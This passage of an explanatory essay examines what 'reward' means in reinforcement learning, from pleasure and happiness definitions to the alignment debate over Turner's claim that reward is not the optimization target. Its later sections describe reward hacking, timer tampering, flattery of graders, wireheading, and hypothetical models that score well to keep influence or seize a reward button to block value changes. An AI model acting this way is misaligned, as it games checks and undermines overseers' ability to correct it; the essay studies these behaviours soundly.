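Related experiments let an animal lick one substance while a tube delivers another to its stomach. They suggest that what reaches the gut affects how much the animal eats in the long run more than taste does, as the account predicts. Fructose fits the account less well, because it produces little of the gut's signal even though the body can use it and it can taste sweeter than glucose.

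On this account, pleasure corresponds to the change in φ rather than to r or V. This change enters the learning rule alongside the reward. A strong liking for a sweetener would then be both a real pleasure and a mistaken estimate.

### Why the number isn't pleasure

People often assume that a program with a high reward is having a good time, or would be if it could feel anything. A little algebra makes this hard to maintain. Suppose someone adds a constant c to every reward in a task that never ends. The value of every state then rises by

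c + γc + γ²c + … = c ÷ (1 − γ)

Every option's return changes by the same amount, so the best option remains the best. If the designer of the can-collecting robot takes 10 off every reward, for example, the three returns in the robot's table each fall by 100, to −87.6, −87.8 and −88.0, and the robot should still recharge. If reward were pleasure, the robot would have a pleasant life under the original rewards and a wretched one under the reduced rewards, although the best behaviour is the same in both cases.

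The argument works only if the agent can't affect how long the task lasts. In the maze, each step before the escape earns −1. Adding 2 to the reward for every step would make each one earn 1, so the robot would do best to stay in the maze forever.

Adding a constant to every reward can also affect how an agent learns, even when it leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Singh and colleagues tested reward functions that gave a positive number for being free of hunger and 0 for everything else, and a wider group that could use any two numbers. Rewards of 1 and 0 differ from rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 only by a constant, but the best function in the first group did very poorly compared with the best in the wider group. The agents' initial estimates were close to 0, so when rewards were negative, untried actions looked better than tried ones. Singh and colleagues think this encouraged useful exploration.

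The algebra therefore shows that a reward of 0 doesn't have to mark the point where good turns into bad, though the constant may still affect some of what a learner does. Pleasure does seem to have a neutral point, since most people can tell whether an experience is pleasant or unpleasant as well as whether it is better than another.

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use the added constant to argue that an agent's happiness can't be its reward. They leave aside whether artificial agents feel anything. Their alternative is the prediction error, computed from the agent's own estimate of value:

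happiness = r + γV(new) − V(old)

If every reward rises by c, each V rises by c ÷ (1 − γ) once the agent has adjusted. The sum then gains c from the reward and loses (1 − γ) × c ÷ (1 − γ) = c from the change in V, so happiness on this definition stays the same.

Daswani and Leike split happiness into "payout", which is how far the reward exceeds what the agent expected, and "good news", which is how far the agent's prospects improve beyond what it expected. In their example, Mary gets a free drink on a budget flight. As she starts to drink it, she hears that the engines have failed. The payout is positive, but the news is so bad that she is unhappy overall. If she had boarded the plane expecting it to crash, the announcement would have changed little, and she would have been happy about the drink.

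The second half of the example is hard to accept as an account of happiness, since few people would call someone happy who calmly expects to die in a crash. The definition also implies that an agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero, however good that world is. Daswani and Leike connect this with findings that people often return to their usual level of happiness after winning a lottery or having an accident. They admit that the definition doesn't explain why people's usual levels differ.

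Daswani and Leike tested the definition on data from a smartphone experiment in which 18,420 people gambled and reported how happy they were, but the results were inconclusive. Predictions from a model based on the definition had an average correlation of 0.56 with the reports, and a model that added up people's rewards did about as well, at 0.59. The expected reward in the game was close to 0, so reward and prediction error were nearly the same. Gambles with a high average payout would test the definition better, because the two models would then make different predictions for someone who wins exactly as much as they expected.

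Daswani and Leike still identify pleasure with reward, and deny only that happiness is the same as either. Their own argument seems to count against the first claim. If pleasure were reward, adding a positive constant to every reward would make an agent's every moment more pleasant without changing its optimal behaviour or its happiness, as they define it.

Economists write "utility" where an engineer would write "reward", but they mean a different quantity. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, explains that an engineer's reward is a known function that someone specifies from outside and an algorithm maximises. An economist's utility is part of a person's preferences, and the economist has to estimate it from the person's choices. Suppose a bus company has to decide when to replace its engines. An engineer would write down the costs of a new engine and of a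 breakdown, and calculate the best time to replace one. An economist would look at when the manager replaced engines, and infer how much the manager minded each cost.

"Agent" also means different things in the two fields. Economists use it for the manager, while engineers use it for the algorithm and treat any manager as part of the environment, who may be the source of the reward. Saying that "the agent's reward reflects its preferences" is therefore natural in economics, where the preferences come first. In engineering the order is usually reversed, because the designer chooses the reward before the algorithm has learned to prefer anything.

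The added constant also limits what economists can learn from choices. If adding the same amount to every reward in an endless task changes no choice, no record of choices can reveal that amount. Even the most complete recovery of rewards from behaviour that Rawat describes leaves one constant undetermined. An economist who watched the manager for years could therefore learn which outcomes the manager preferred and by how much, but not whether any of them was good.

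## The view that a reward signal is evidence of value

The learning rule uses the can-collecting robot's reward to change the robot's estimates, and the total reward the robot collects measures how well it does. One number can serve both purposes because a designer chose it to do so. In the talk *Evidentialism about Reward* (May 2026), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx asked whether anything in people could serve both, and called this the puzzle of reward. A signal that teaches from birth has to be simple, like the taste of sugar, but people's goals are often complex. For example, a father may want his daughter to flourish, which none of his nerves can detect.

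### Innate signals or acquired goals

One common answer, which de Font-Reaulx calls nativism, is that reward is a signal set off innately by certain things, such as rich food, sex and injury. Anything else, such as a banknote, has value only because it leads to one of these. This suits temporal-difference learning, which works best when reward is a stable number that always depends on the same things.

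If people ultimately seek reward signals, then science and love are only ways of getting more of them. This is also a familiar objection to the theory that people seek only pleasure. The best possible life would consist of pressing a button that triggered the signal. De Font-Reaulx points out that people treat similar behaviour, such as compulsively scrolling through bad news, as a disorder, and can resist it when they reflect.

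A nativist can answer the first objection by adding to the list of innate rewards. Rigoli cites evidence that very young children seek bonding and joint attention in every culture studied, and that curiosity often motivates them without any other benefit. *AI Alignment and Human Reward* suggests that a life high in reward would also involve achievement and excellence, if some rewards explain why people do things for their own sake. Even with a longer list, though, a machine could presumably set off the signal for achievement without any achievement.

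The other common answer is that reward is progress towards a goal, possibly an acquired one. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, note that a hamburger may be worth less to a committed vegetarian, or to someone nervous before an exam. Reinforcement learning can treat hunger as part of the agent's environment, but they find it harder to see a mood or a moral attitude that way. They propose instead that people learn target levels for things such as money and professional status, and that getting closer to a target is rewarding in the same way as becoming less hungry or thirsty.

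Suppose a student who wants to become a lawyer is 3 units short of the grades she needs and 4 units short of the money. By one measure, her distance from the goal is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A grant that covers all the money she lacks reduces the distance to 3, so its reward is 2. A student without this goal would get no reward of this kind from the same grant.

In an experiment that Juechems and Summerfield describe, people stocked a virtual zoo that paid according to the number of the scarcer animal, so a zoo with two lions and six elephants earned 2. When people chose new animals, the zoo's imbalance affected their choices about as much as the numbers on offer did, and activity in part of the prefrontal cortex tracked how far each choice restored the balance. Because the pay rule made balance profitable, the experiment is better evidence that people can track such a goal than that they acquire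 such goals in ordinary life.

Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, go further and define reward as a signal that "measures the agent's performance with respect to its current goal". A skier looking for friends is rewarded by finding them, and a skier in a slalom race by a fast finish. In a companion study, *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* (2023), they tested a formula that includes both goals and outside rewards:

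reward used in learning = ω × (1 if the goal is met, 0 if not) + (1 − ω) × outside reward

Suppose a customer wants the best ice cream in a shop, and chocolate is worth 0.6 to her. If ω is 0.56, chocolate gives her 0.56 + 0.44 × 0.6 = 0.82 when it is the best flavour there. If the shop also has pistachio, which she likes more, chocolate gives her only 0.44 × 0.6 = 0.26.

The figure of 0.56 is the average Molinaro and Collins estimated for 800 people in an earlier experiment. These people learned which symbol in each pair paid more often. One symbol paid 10 points a quarter of the time, or 2.5 on average, but was the worse of its pair. Another paid 1 point three quarters of the time, or 0.75 on average, and was the better of its pair. When the experimenters later offered these two symbols together, people chose the one worth 2.5 only 42% of the time. Across seven data sets, the formula explained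 such choices at least as well as a model that rescales each payment to the range available. But the formula still gives outside reward a weight of 0.44, so it doesn't support the view that reward is only success at a goal.

It is also unclear where the goals come from. De Font-Reaulx argues that if people learn their goals, that learning needs something to aim at, which goals were supposed to supply. Juechems and Summerfield admit that their account becomes circular here and that they don't know how people compute goals. Molinaro and Collins think this circularity is probably real. Meeting a goal brings reward, which can raise the goal's value and make the person choose it again. They suggest this could explain habits and compulsive drug-seeking.

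This explains how a goal might persist, but not how the first one started. A better reply is that some learning changes what an animal pursues even though the learning isn't directed at any goal. For example, the rats that Rigoli discusses came to value a cue for its own sake because it had come before sugar water. Molinaro and Collins also describe "goal contagion", in which people pick up goals from others. The objection therefore seems weaker than de Font-Reaulx suggests, although the innate rewards that start the process still need explaining.

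### Reward as a clue

De Font-Reaulx proposes that people seek a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, and that the reward signal is only evidence of it. He calls this view evidentialism. Light on the retina helps the brain estimate how far away a tree is, but the estimate is about the tree, not the light. Similarly, the taste of sugar changes a person's estimate of value, but the estimate is about basic value, not the taste.

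Wentworth and Lorell (2024) had already proposed a similar idea in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges the Is-Ought*. They begin with remarks such as "I thought I wanted X", which sound like reports of a mistaken belief and not just a changed urge. In their main example, someone enjoys escamoles, then learns that the dish is ant larvae and feels disgusted. On reflection, the eater attributes the disgust to an automatic aversion to insects. The eater may still feel disgusted, but no longer sees that as much reason to think the dish is bad.

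In the formal version, a hidden parameter θ determines the basic value of each step the agent takes. The agent never observes θ. It receives signals whose probabilities depend on θ, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

new belief in θ = old belief in θ × probability of the signal if θ is true ÷ overall probability of the signal

The agent then estimates the value of a situation by averaging over the possibilities, giving more weight to the more likely ones. An ordinary Markov decision process is the special case in which the signal always equals basic value and the agent treats it that way.

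Suppose a woman has never eaten a doughnut, and that doughnuts are worth either +1 or −1 to her, with equal odds. She will taste sweetness with probability 0.8 if they are worth +1, and 0.4 if they are worth −1. She takes a bite, and it is sweet. The probability that doughnuts are worth +1 is now

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 2/3

so their expected worth is 2/3 − 1/3 = 0.33. Then she finds out that her brother had slipped her a pill that makes everything taste sweet. She would have tasted sweetness whatever doughnuts were worth, so the taste is no evidence at all.

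| What she knows | Probability that doughnuts are worth +1 | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.5 | 0 |
| The bite was sweet | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| The bite was sweet because of the pill | 0.5 | 0 |
| The bite was not sweet, and there was no pill | 0.25 | −0.5 |

A nativist can also explain why she loses interest in the doughnut, since without the pill the next one may not taste sweet. The two views differ more over whether she should want more pills. If sweetness is the reward, she now has a reason to want them, but if it is only evidence of value, a pill that fakes it has no value to her. De Font-Reaulx concludes that a rational agent of this kind would not press the button. This is an attractive result, but many people knowingly drink diet cola because it tastes sweet. An evidentialist could say that the pleasure has some basic value, but then the pleasure from the button would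 have it too.

Evidentialism also gives an agent a reason to avoid choices it can't undo. If the woman had to order a year's supply before tasting anything, the expected worth of each doughnut would be 0. If she could taste one first, without a pill, and order only if it was sweet, the expected worth would be 0.6 × 0.33 = 0.2, because the chance of a sweet bite is 0.6. Any learner that doesn't know its rewards can gain by trying things first. But on the evidentialist view, the woman is still uncertain after the reward, because there is a one-in-three chance that the sweet doughnuts are bad for her by her own standards.

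### Learning without Bayes' rule

It would be surprising if a mouse applied Bayes' rule to hypotheses about basic value, but De Font-Reaulx points out that it may not need to. The learner can instead use the observed signal in place of the reward in the ordinary temporal-difference rule. Its estimates converge on the right values if it keeps a separate estimate for each situation, the usual conditions for this kind of learning hold, and the signal is unbiased. A signal is unbiased if its average for each step equals the basic value of that step, though any single signal may be far off.

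The doughnut shows how demanding this is. If sweetness sends a signal of 1 and its absence sends 0, the average signal is 0.8 for good doughnuts and 0.4 for bad ones, so the learner will end up thinking that bad doughnuts are worth having. If sweetness sends 2 and its absence sends −3, the averages are

0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1 for good doughnuts
0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 3 = −1 for bad doughnuts

and the learner gets both right. Evolution would have had to set the signals to something like these values.

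This simple learner also can't respond to the news about the pill. With a learning rate of 0.1, a signal of 2 raises its estimate from 0 to 0.2, and the rule has no step that undoes the increase. De Font-Reaulx's account therefore also needs reasoning that can change values directly. In his example, someone wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less without tasting it.

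### When the evidence misleads

De Font-Reaulx gives a case in which learning fails because basic value lies in healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar. Bayes' rule doesn't help if the agent is wrong about how signals arise. Suppose a factory makes doughnuts that are worth −1 to the woman but taste sweet 80% of the time, and she still believes that bad doughnuts taste sweet only 40% of the time. Each sweet doughnut doubles her odds that they are good, and each one that isn't sweet divides those odds by three. After eight sweet doughnuts out of ten, she puts the odds at 2⁸ ÷ 3², or about 28 to 1, and their expected worth at 0.93. Eating more of them will probably make her more certain that they are good, even though they are bad.

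De Font-Reaulx compares a manufactured signal to an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know its source. But the woman has to discover the source, and the calorie count helps only if she already thinks that health matters. She could have learned that from other signals, such as nausea or tiredness. Different signals might then correct one another, much as touch can correct sight. If all her signals were wrong in the same way, she could not use them to find the error, but the same is true of someone whose senses were all subject to the same illusion.

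A more serious problem is that nobody ever observes basic value. When we judge a tree's distance by sight, the tree is at some actual distance, so our estimate can be right or wrong. De Font-Reaulx replies that evidentialism does not require real values in the world. In his view, basic value is a quantity that the mind represents, and it affects motivation in proportion to its size. He gives the example of Kurt, who tries to be as holy as possible. A psychologist could explain everything Kurt does even if nothing is holy.

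That seems to account for Kurt's behaviour. But if nothing is holy, it is hard to see what would make one of Kurt's estimates more accurate than another, unless the right answer is always zero. The proof that learning converges assumes there is a true θ to converge on. A comment on Wentworth and Lorell's essay similarly suggests that people's desires can shift as they learn and think, without converging on anything.

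A follow-up essay, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, offers one reply, using the example of an object that exists only in a computer-generated video. A viewer can still learn about the object, for example by finding a scratch on it, because the images fit together. By analogy, a person's values might be whatever makes their reward signals fit together. Beliefs about value could then be right or wrong, but the case of sugar becomes harder to explain. A signal that always responds to sugar is consistent, so it would count as misleading only if the person's other signals fitted together better without it.

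Another approach starts from preferences. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that a reward of 7 gets its meaning only from preferences between ways of behaving. If basic value works the same way, evidentialists still have to say which preferences count, since the woman's preferences change when she hears about the pill. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that identifying values with either represented expected value or intrinsic reward is incomplete. De Font-Reaulx at least avoids identifying value with the signal, but so far the case for basic value rests on argument, not on experiments designed to detect it.

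### An agent that sets its own objective

Samuel Gershman also asks where goals come from, but does not assume that the agent has one fixed quantity to discover. In *Subjective functions*, the agent chooses a goal and gets a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. A higher-level function, which depends on the agent's own state, determines which goals are worth choosing. Gershman's main candidate is expected prediction error, the discounted sum of the prediction errors that the agent can expect while it pursues the goal. If its estimates stay fixed in the meantime, the intermediate terms cancel and leave

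expected prediction error = value the agent would actually get − value it currently estimates

Some invented numbers show which goals this favours:

| Goal | Actual value | Estimated value | Expected prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a familiar maze | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Solve an impossible maze | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solve a maze it has begun to learn | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The agent chooses the third maze and loses interest while mastering it. An agent that only maximised value would keep returning to the familiar one. Gershman also allows a mixture of the two aims, because people may still prefer better outcomes when they have nothing left to learn.

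An agent that can choose its own rewards might make every situation highly rewarding. De Font-Reaulx's agent would reject these rewards as bad evidence of value. Gershman's agent would gain little from them because it would come to expect them, and its prediction errors would fall to zero. But a drug that triggered prediction errors directly, no matter how well the agent had learned to expect it, might still appeal to Gershman's agent.

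Gershman cites experiments in which researchers attached pencils to a wall, some within easy reach of four- and five-year-olds and some so high that the children had to jump. Most children who were told to fetch a pencil took a low one. Children who were invited to make a game of it tended to jump for a high one. The result of a jump is harder to predict, and children learn more from it about what they can do, so this behavior fits the theory, although they may simply have liked jumping.

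The theory also requires the agent to predict its own errors. If it knew that its estimate for the third maze was 0.5 too low, it could raise the estimate. The agent might do better to look for signs that it is improving. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues propose in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* that people choose goals partly by a hidden form of learning progress. Gershman acknowledges that the framework is not yet a practical algorithm.

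Gershman says the decision to have a baby can radically change what a person finds rewarding. On de Font-Reaulx's view, what the person ultimately seeks never changes, so a new mother who stops caring about promotion has revised her estimate of how much promotion was worth. She might behave the same way under either theory.

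## The dispute in AI alignment over calling reward a goal

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have a practical reason to ask whether a trained system wants its reward. A cleaning robot that wants clean floors is fairly safe to leave alone, but one that wants the score its makers give it for clean floors might get a higher score by taking over the computer that produces it. Researchers call this wireheading, after electrodes like the ones in Olds's rats. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that reinforcement learning typically involves "creating a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal", and expected such systems to wirehead as they became more intelligent.

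Alex Turner thinks this worry comes largely from the word "reward". In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner points out that the word has pleasant associations, so people who hear that a system gets reward tend to assume that it wants more. But Turner argues that in training, the reward number only strengthens the computations that came before it. Whether the system wants that number is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

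### One step of training

Turner's essay concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy (the rule by which a system chooses actions) without requiring it to predict what the actions will lead to. Take a policy that has one adjustable number, θ, and chooses between two actions:

probability of A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−θ))

At θ = 0 the two actions are equally likely. The policy tries one of them, the reward function scores it, and a learning rule changes θ:

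new θ = old θ + step size × score × slope

The slope is the rate at which the logarithm of the chosen action's probability rises with θ. At θ = 0 it is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. If the policy tries A and scores 1, and the step size is 1, θ becomes 0.5 and the probability of A rises from 0.50 to 0.62. Other results would have changed the policy differently:

| Action tried | Score | New θ | New probability of A |
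|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| A | 2 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| A | −1 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| B | 1 | −0.5 | 0.38 |

The last two rows produce the same policy, although one followed a score of −1 and the other a score of 1. The score went to the learning rule, which used it to set the size and direction of the change in θ. The policy never received the score as an input. Common versions of the method replace the score with a prediction error, as the actor-critic model does.

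Sam Ringer makes the same point in *Models don't get reward* (2022) by comparing training to asking 100 dogs to sit, breeding the ones that do and killing the rest. This eventually produces a dog that sits on command, but "No dog ever gets given a biscuit". The comparison is a little misleading, because a policy-gradient method repeatedly changes one system instead of choosing among many. But the policy doesn't receive its reward either, at least in systems like the one in the table, though a designer could build a policy that takes its past scores as an input.

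Turner later withdrew the claim that reward always strengthens existing computations. The learning rule makes an action more likely in a given situation, and in a large network it may do this by producing a new computation. For example, an agent that already runs away from wolves might meet a bear and learn to run away from large furry animals.

### Turner's two claims

Turner's first claim is that systems trained this way will not mainly value their reward signal for its own sake. The test is to give a system a choice between reward without the task and the task without reward. Turner calls a system a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task, even if it has no explicit idea of reward.

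In Turner's main example, someone goes out for pizza with friends, and the taste of the pizza triggers reward in the brain. Learning then strengthens the thoughts that led to the pizza, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it'll be fun to see my friends". If the person had instead been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, learning would have strengthened that thought, and enough such episodes could produce someone who pursues reward itself. Turner therefore accepts that reward-seeking can develop, but thinks it develops most directly in a system that already makes some decisions for the sake of reward.

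Turner also concedes that most people would probably choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. This would be a serious problem for the first claim if pleasure were the brain's reward signal, but Turner doesn't assume it is.

Turner uses "cognition-updater" in place of "reward" to help readers resist the associations of the usual term. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. "The robot will seize the reward button" sounds plausible, but calling it the "cognition-updater button" makes readers ask why the robot would want its cognition updated. A robot that cares about putting trash away has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would strengthen button-pressing and the robot would end up putting away less trash. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped produce the essay, notes that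 even a robot with no interest in reward might still seize the button to prevent people from changing its values.

The second claim is that a reward function is not a utility function. A utility function measures how good each outcome is relative to the others, whereas a reward function determines how training changes the system. Designers sometimes reward intermediate steps that they don't care about, because this speeds up learning, much as the penalty for thirst helped Singh and colleagues' simulated creatures.

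Turner first concluded from this that reward is not an optimization target "at all". In a revised version of the essay, he claims only that reward does not automatically describe the trained AI's values. This claim is much easier to defend. It is also compatible with the reward hypothesis, since a designer could express a goal perfectly as a reward function and still get a system that pursues something else.

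### What training selects for

Researchers select systems for reward by choosing learning rules that raise scores and keeping the systems that score well. Some of Turner's critics therefore expect training to favour systems that aim at the score. Such a system can score as well as one that aims at the task, and it scores higher whenever doing the task well doesn't earn the highest score.

Turner replies that the same argument would imply that people mainly pursue genetic fitness, since evolution selected for it, yet people mostly pursue other things. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always goes with it. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, training favours seeking red things just as much as seeking reward.

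Critics have a good answer to the second point, namely that few things go with reward every time. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 programming tasks, five of which have faulty tests that only wrong code can pass. A model that always writes correct code will pass 95 tasks, while one that writes whatever passes the tests will pass all 100. Training will therefore tend to make the first model more like the second, unless it never happens to try the wrong code. A human grader who likes flattery would have a similar effect.

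However, a model that wants high scores is not the only kind that passes all 100. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) describes three kinds of motivation that could do equally well in a simple model of training:

- a system might seek reward, or something else closely tied to its own selection by training;
- it might have some long-term goal, and score well so that training and the developer leave it with influence that it can use later;
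- it might have a mixture of narrower motives, such as writing correct code in most cases and satisfying faulty tests when it finds them.

Scores alone can't distinguish these systems, though they might behave very differently once training ends. Seeking reward is the more general strategy. If a sixth kind of faulty test appears, a system that seeks high scores can work out what to do, while a system with a separate habit for each fault has to learn a new habit. But if developers use only a few kinds of scoring, a few habits may be enough.

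Besides running the learning rule, developers might test a model by offering it a high score for something harmful. A model that cared only about reward would accept, and the developers would then try to remove that tendency before release. A model that wanted to keep its influence might refuse. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that reward is a natural goal for a system to pursue because it is simple and requires no unnecessary reasoning about means, but that several other goals are natural for the same reasons.

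Some writers argue that reward-seeking is mathematically inevitable, citing theorems that show certain learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the most reward. Turner objects that these theorems assume conditions that real systems don't meet, such as trying every action. If a drug on the other side of the world would be extremely rewarding, the ideal algorithm would eventually send you there to take it. People mostly don't do this because they don't try everything, and an AI system that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. Turner's objection answers the claim of inevitability, but the argument about faulty tests mostly still holds, because a system can discover that flattery gets high scores without trying everything.

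### Systems that plan

The policy in the table couldn't pursue its score because it had no representation of it, but a system that predicts the results of its actions might. Turner agrees that AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a planning agent, would maximise reward, but doubts that real systems become more like it as they improve. A commenter on Turner's 2024 essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* replies that game-playing programs such as AlphaGo already combine learned habits with a search that directly maximises reward, and expects future AI systems to develop in this direction.

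*When is reward ever the optimization target* cites a dispute between Turner and the writer gwern, who argued that reward is the target of a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. They disagree about AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing itself. AlphaZero searches through possible moves and, where the search stops, uses a neural network to estimate how good the position is. Turner therefore thinks the program aims at what the network has learned to value, which may be something that only correlated with winning in the past. Gwern considers the network only a shortcut, because the more the program searches, the more the true results of the game correct the network's estimates.

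An invented chess position shows how both sides could be right. The network estimates that capturing the queen gives a 90% chance of winning, because captures usually help, but this capture allows checkmate four moves later. If the program searches only two moves ahead, it takes the queen. If it searches five moves ahead, it finds that the capture loses and plays something else. The reward for winning is the same in both cases, but only the deeper search overrides the network's estimate. Turner accepts that reward is the target when a program chooses its actions mainly by searching for those that lead to reward, so the disagreement is partly about how much the program's choices depend on that search.

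Even a perfect chess program of this kind wouldn't try to change the number that records its wins, because it considers only chess moves, and none of them changes the computer's memory. A planner could maximise a reward function in this sense without being a wireheader. To become one, it would also need a world model that includes the machine computing its reward, and a way to affect that machine.

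### Systems that know about their scores

Language models do have information about that machine, because they learn about AI training from text before reinforcement learning begins. A model can infer that someone is probably scoring its answer even if it never sees the score. It can then reason about what would score well, and if it reasons correctly, training strengthens that reasoning.

One of Turner's original arguments doesn't hold for language models. In 2022, Turner asked why a system early in training would think about reward rather than, say, the colour of the walls. This is a fair question about a robot that learns everything from experience, but Turner has since accepted that language models may already have thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, partly for this reason and partly because models may have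 learned from what they read that clever AIs always want reward. But Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't turn a model into a reward optimizer unless someone tells or trains it to be one.

A system can also care about its score only as a means to something else. One writer who largely agrees with Turner imagines aliens who train a captive human to complete alien sentences. After every wrong answer, they operate on the captive's brain to make the right answer more likely next time. The captive notices that the aliens have left the answers lying around, and copies them to avoid more surgery. The captive then scores very well, but values the scores only as a way to keep an intact brain and perhaps escape. A trained system that reasoned like this would take reward into account without ultimately wanting it.

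Some critics argue that a system that constantly uses reward as a means could easily come to value it for its own sake, since the line between means and ends is blurred even in people. The rats that came to value a cue for its own sake are a possible example, though they don't show that the same would happen in a language model.

### The algorithm's target and the policy's

One commenter on Turner's essay suggested stating the target of the learning algorithm separately from the target of the policy, and not talking about what "the agent" optimizes. The policy-gradient example shows why this helps. If A scores 1 and B scores 0, the expected score equals the probability of A. At θ = 0, a small increase in θ raises the expected score by 0.25 times as much. The learning rule moves θ by 0.5 when the policy tries A and by 0 when it tries B, so its average move is

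0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25

The average move therefore points exactly along the slope of the expected score. In this sense the algorithm does optimize reward, although each step is based only on what the policy happened to try. The policy tends to choose A, but it is so simple that it would be odd to say it has a target.

The same commenter compared Turner's title to the claim that evolution doesn't optimize for genetic fitness because people don't. Biologists who say evolution favours fitness usually know that people want other things. Researchers who say an agent maximizes reward may likewise be describing what training selects for. Turner insists that many researchers, including Turner at one time, did confuse the training algorithm's target with the trained policy's.

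Another proposal distinguishes target states from success metrics. Target states are the situations an agent tries to bring about, such as eating an ice cream. A success metric is the quantity that the agent or its training process uses to evaluate those situations, such as the reward signal from eating the ice cream. On this view, Turner is right that agents typically don't pursue reward as a target state, but wrong to treat reward as merely something that shapes them, because it is still their success metric.

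The proposal's main argument concerns agents that keep learning while they act. A woman who knows one good restaurant must decide whether to return or try a new one. She can't tell from her present target states how much a chance of discovering something better is worth. She needs some quantity to compare a reliable meal with new information, and according to the proposal, this quantity comes from reward. A model whose training has stopped no longer has to make this trade-off to learn new targets.

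The argument is plausible for agents that compare options deliberately. But the policy in the table also explores, because it sometimes tries B, and it doesn't represent any success metric. Only the learning rule uses the score. The proposal also appeals to the theory that brains put values on a common scale, which Hayden and Niv dispute. "Success metric" therefore describes the role of reward in training well, but calling it the agent's own metric requires evidence that the agent uses it.

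### What reward hacking shows

AI developers often find models scoring well by unintended means, which they call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to write a function may write code that just returns the answers needed to pass the tests. Many people have asked Turner whether this shows that reward was the optimization target after all.

In a later essay, Turner answers that "reward hacking" has covered two kinds of behaviour since at least 2016. In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended way to produce work that scores well, as in the case of the function. In reward optimization, a system tries to raise the score for its own sake, for example by rewriting the program that calculates it. Turner says that nearly all observed reward hacking is specification gaming, which the 2022 essay was not about.

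A model's written reasoning may not settle the question either. Suppose a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward". Turner lists several possible explanations:

- it uses "reward" loosely to mean doing well;
- it repeats a way of talking that it learned from texts about AI;
- it wants reward as a means to something else;
- it values reward for its own sake.

Only the last of these four motives would count against Turner's first claim. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the claim hard to test, because all four motives could produce the same sentence and the same code. The main experiments on reward-seeking models try to tell such motives apart by creating situations where they lead to different choices.

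The line between reward tampering and specification gaming isn't always clear. A critic raised the case of a model that had to make a program run faster and changed the timer so that the program appeared to take no time. The developer would have the same useless program either way, but the model's behaviour counts as reward tampering if the timer is part of the reward function, and as specification gaming if the timer only supplies information to the reward function, as a camera might.

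*Confusion around the term reward hacking* describes a definition under which a model hacks its reward if it does something undesired that gets a high score from the reward function that trained it. Flattery counts if the scoring favours it more than the developers intended. An observer applying this definition has to know how the developers trained the model, but not what the model wants. A finding of reward hacking in this sense therefore can't by itself refute a claim about what the model values.

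Turner's distinction still matters for safety. If a model's goal were the reward number itself, its developers would have to protect the machinery that computes it, whereas better tests might be more useful if the goal were to pass tests by any means. But some critics worry about a model that constantly looks for whatever would make its grader give a high score, without ever tampering with the grader. Under Turner's published prediction, such a model would not count as a reward optimizer if it only found unintended ways to complete tasks, though it could be dangerous for many of the same reasons as a model that did count.

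### From "reward" to "reinforcement"

In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, written in March 2024, Turner calls "reward" possibly the worst name for the signal when asking whether a system will care about it, and uses "reinforcement signal" instead. Turner also claims that nobody had yet used reinforcement learning to train an artificial system that intentionally sought to maximise reward. This second claim, made before the main experiments on the question, is about AI systems, and renaming the signal cannot settle it.

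The objection to suggestive names is old in AI. Turner's *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024) quotes a memo advising programmers against calling part of a program "UNDERSTAND" before showing that it understood anything. According to the memo, a programmer should instead use a name like "G0034" and see whether anyone could still be convinced that the part had to do with understanding. "Cognition-updater" similarly replaces the suggestive name "reward", although "cognition" is itself a suggestive name for a single number θ.

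Not everyone thinks the vocabulary causes the mistakes. One commenter on *Dreams of AI alignment* uses the phrase "the purpose of RL is to maximise reward" without being confused by it, and would prefer Turner to criticise bad arguments instead of words. One can test an argument by replacing "reward" with Turner's phrase and seeing whether the argument still works. Another commenter says one well-known argument for AI risk passes this test, because its author could replace "reward" with "thing that resulted in reinforcement". Bostrom's argument does worse because, without the word "reward", it needs some other reason to expect a system to seek the signal that changes it. Turner says misleading terms led to about 3,000 hours of wasted work, which suggests that even specialists don't always apply the test.

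Turner's preferred term brings "reward" closer to what behaviour analysts call reinforcement. A reply in the same discussion, apparently by Turner, says that "reinforcement" is better than "reward", though not perfectly neutral. It does suggest wanting less strongly, but behaviour analysts already use the word for both a procedure and its result. In AI it could similarly mean the score, the change to θ or the higher probability of A. Even "reinforcement signal" fits only some of the rows in the table. When the policy tries A and scores −1, the probability of A falls to 0.38, which a behaviour analyst would call punishment.

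## Whether strengthening, pleasure and pursuit come apart in animals and people

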